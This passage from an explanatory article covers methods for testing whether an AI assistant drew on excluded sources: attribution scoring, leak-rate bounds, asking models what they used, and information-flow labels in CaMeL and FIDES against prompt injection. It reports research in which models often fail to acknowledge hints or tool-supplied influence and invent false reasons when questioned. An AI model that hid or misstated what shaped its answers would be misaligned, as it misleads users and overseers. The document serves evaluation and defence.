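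The usual alternative, leave-one-out, removes one source at a time. It takes one calculation per source and can miss influence that sources share. Suppose the rules exclude both a Reddit thread and its archived copy, and either one is enough to produce the coffee claim. Removing only one of them would leave the claim in the answer.

| Sources in the context | Probability of the claim | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) |
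|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 2.2 |
| Only the thread | 90% | 2.2 |
| Only the copy | 90% | 2.2 |
| Neither | 10% | −2.2 |

When the thread and the copy are both present, removing either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores each at zero. ContextCite also tries versions with neither source. The value averages 2.2 with the thread and 0 without it, so the thread and the copy each score about 2.2. But if the second source were a permitted newspaper article, leave-one-out would give the more relevant result, because noninterference keeps permitted sources fixed.

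With two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three other methods. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. But a planted instruction has an unusually strong effect, so this result doesn't show how well ContextCite would detect a mild influence from a Reddit post.

A passage that scores zero may still have influenced the answer, because the fitting method deliberately sets small weights to zero. It does this because a few passages usually explain most of an answer. ContextCite also examines only the final context, so it can't detect whether a page changed the agent's earlier searches. It requires the probability the model assigns to a given text, which some commercial services don't provide. A developer could run the calculations on a smaller model instead, but *AttriBoT*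 (2024), which introduces faster leave-one-out methods, found that smaller substitutes gave scores less faithful to those of the original model.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose a tester plants a detail for each of 300 questions, runs the assistant once on each, and finds the details in none of the answers. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of 300 clean independent runs would be (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

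*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If none of 300 runs leaks, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1%. For *n* clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs leaks, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The bound covers only leaks that the test can detect. If the planted detail appears in 60% of the answers that use the source, the bound on use is about 1% / 0.6, or 1.7%. This assumes that the detail appears just as often in answers that use the source when the assistant isn't supposed to.

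The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the tester asks 30 questions ten times each, and the assistant either always or never leaks on a given question. The 300 runs then give only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the leak rate is 9.5%. Running one question 300 times would bound the leak rate only for that question.

Even with 300 independent questions, the result applies only to cases like those tested. If the questions were all about drug side effects, the 1% bound doesn't apply to questions about prices, where Reddit may be the only source with an answer. It also doesn't apply to a new version of the model or to pages that someone has written to get around the rule.

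### Asking the model what it used

Asking an assistant whether it used Reddit takes far less computation than hundreds of reruns. Reasoning models also write out their thinking before they answer, and a tester can search this text for signs of Reddit. Both methods depend on models accurately reporting what influenced their answers, and experiments show that models often don't.

In a common experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, then look at the cases in which the hint changed the answer. When Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Models that learned to exploit hints through training with rewards mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

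Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who saw only the answer would usually miss them. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the method used.

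Models may be least likely to mention helpful information. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An excluded page with the right answer is more like a helpful hint than a harmful one.

Models also report less about information that arrives through tools, which is how agents receive most of their sources, than about information in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them signs of a user's opinions, such as emails or a summary of the user's views, and placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. When the answer matched the user's opinion, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were adapting to it if the text came from a tool. The share of all counted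 answers that matched the opinion without such a statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results.

Telling models to name the source of all relevant information didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in openness between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the user's messages. Only GLM 5.2 and two DeepSeek V4 models became more open about tool results.

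These figures probably include some coincidences. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but each topic had two sides, and the answers matched the user's side only 43% to 58% of the time. Some would have matched by chance, with no influence to report. The researchers also required the reasoning to state a decision to adapt the answer, which is stricter than requiring it to mention the email. A second AI judge found such statements more often for every model but confirmed the main pattern.

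Asking a model directly can also produce a false explanation. Hao and colleagues inserted reasons into the models' reasoning, then asked questions such as "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" The models disclosed the inserted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of their replies when it was extreme, such as hatred of humans, and in 14.2% to 70.9% when it sounded reasonable. They often invented other reasons, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The researchers appear to have asked the question even when the model had included Einstein, which would lower the disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1 in particular. But Qwen3-8B rarely included the expected item and still had the lowest rates.

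If a model reports using an excluded source, the tester should check the logs and rerun the task. The tester learns very little from a denial or from reasoning that doesn't mention the source.

### Labelling text by origin

Developers can also build a system that tracks where text came from and blocks any output that depends on an excluded source. Security engineers call this information-flow control. It is most useful when a source is permitted for one purpose but not another. For example, a report on semaglutide might be allowed to use Reddit in its section on patients' experiences but not in its section on dosage. If the rule excluded Reddit from the whole report, blocking the site in the search tool would be simpler.

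1. Each tool attaches a label to the text it returns, such as {FDA} or {Reddit}.
2. When a program or a model combines texts, the result gets all their labels. A summary of an FDA page and a Reddit thread gets {FDA, Reddit}.
3. Before the system releases a section or calls another tool, software outside the model checks the labels. It blocks a dosage section whose label includes Reddit.

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, use such labels to protect agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email. The same design could enforce a source rule.

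CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planning model sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, and writes a program for the task. A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the untrusted text. As the program runs, other software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every tool call. For the semaglutide report, the program could have the second model summarise the Reddit threads in one call and the FDA label in another, so the two summaries would keep separate source labels.

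*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model adjust its plan as results come in. If a result has a more restrictive label than the text the planner has already seen, FIDES stores the result and shows the planner only a name for it. The planner can pass the stored text to a tool without reading it, or have a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about it. The planner can also open the text, but its context then takes on the more restrictive label. A yes-or-no answer still lets the source influence the plan, but it carries at most one bit of information.

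### What the labels guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program, but the text can still affect which existing steps run. For example, a program might contain the instruction "if the Reddit thread mentions a shortage, include the FDA's shortage list". Every word of the list comes from the FDA, but whether it appears in the report depends on the Reddit thread. A system that only tracks copied or combined text would label the list {FDA}, leaving out Reddit.

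FIDES has a similar limit. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what someone could infer from the agent's choice of steps. They considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from writing anything public after using a tool that might read secret data.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) found that FIDES-style tracking missed 23 of 40 cases of such indirect influence and 9 of 15 cases in which the information was spread over several fragments. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, missed 3 of the 40 and none of the 15. But every case in these two groups contained a real influence, so the tests didn't measure how often either system would raise a false alarm.

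*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers stronger guarantees by defining a programming language for agents and proving noninterference theorems for it. It also identifies a gap in CaMeL. If a program fails, CaMeL tries again, and the new attempt starts without labels even though it depends on earlier error messages, which text from an excluded source could have affected.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an agent could put untrusted text into its instructions to a second agent, which then treated the text as trusted. Running CaMeL separately in each agent didn't prevent this. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. In a research system, a subagent's report would need to carry the labels of every page it used.

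A developer who adapts FIDES for source rules also has to add a check on the final answer, because Costa and colleagues checked only tool calls. Such a check can't cover what a model learned in training, because that knowledge has no labels.

### Why labels become too broad

Labels are easy to track when a program copies text, but much harder when a model reads several texts and writes a new one, because nobody can reliably tell from the output which inputs affected it. The safe choice is to give the output the labels of everything in the model's context.

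Suppose an agent reads nine health agency pages and one Reddit snippet before it writes the section on dosage. Under strict tracking, every sentence in that section gets the label {Reddit}, even one copied word for word from an agency page. The snippet stays in the conversation history, so the agent's later searches and notes also get the label, and soon the system blocks almost everything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of such defences, notes that strict tracking is sound but often labels too much.

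Gregory, Domico and colleagues call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They simulated systems with different numbers, types and arrangements of agents. Some designs kept more of the system usable, but none could prevent label creep entirely.

The drawback is clear on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it. The basic agent puts every result directly into the model's context, while FIDES stores some of them separately.

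| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES's checks stopped every attack that the researchers considered real, but turning them on lowered its scores by 4.5 to 16.2 points. Replacing an unprotected basic agent with FIDES would lower scores by 16 to 46 points, because storing text separately also makes tasks harder. Using the stronger o1 model instead of GPT-4o raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty in using the system.

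Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents. In a later test, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers had adapted CaMeL for their test and were comparing it with their own system, which completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning on CaMeL's rules halved CaMeL's score on the banking tasks to 37.5%, while the paper's own agent enforced rules with almost no loss. That comparison covered only 16 tasks. All these tests involved prompt injection, so enforcing a source rule could reduce performance by more or less than they found.

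### Removing a label safely

Because labels only accumulate, a usable system needs a way to remove them, such as having a person check a text and approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with ten tasks for an agent. If the user approves the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. Otherwise, the user has to approve each action. For a source rule, a person could compare a paragraph on dosage with the FDA label and remove the {Reddit} label if the FDA label contains everything in the paragraph. This check shows that the FDA label supports the paragraph, but Reddit may still have affected which facts the agent included.

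Software can also look for a narrower label for a response. Costa and colleagues describe work by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which texts influenced a response, then has the model answer again using only those texts. The new response needs only the labels of those texts. If the estimate leaves out an important text, the new response may be worse, but the model can't draw on text it no longer receives.

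A developer could apply the same idea to the dosage section by starting a new model call that contains only the question and the permitted pages. The call should leave out the earlier conversation, whose notes may repeat what the agent read on Reddit. The developer should also run the search for those pages separately, or Reddit could still affect which ones the model receives.
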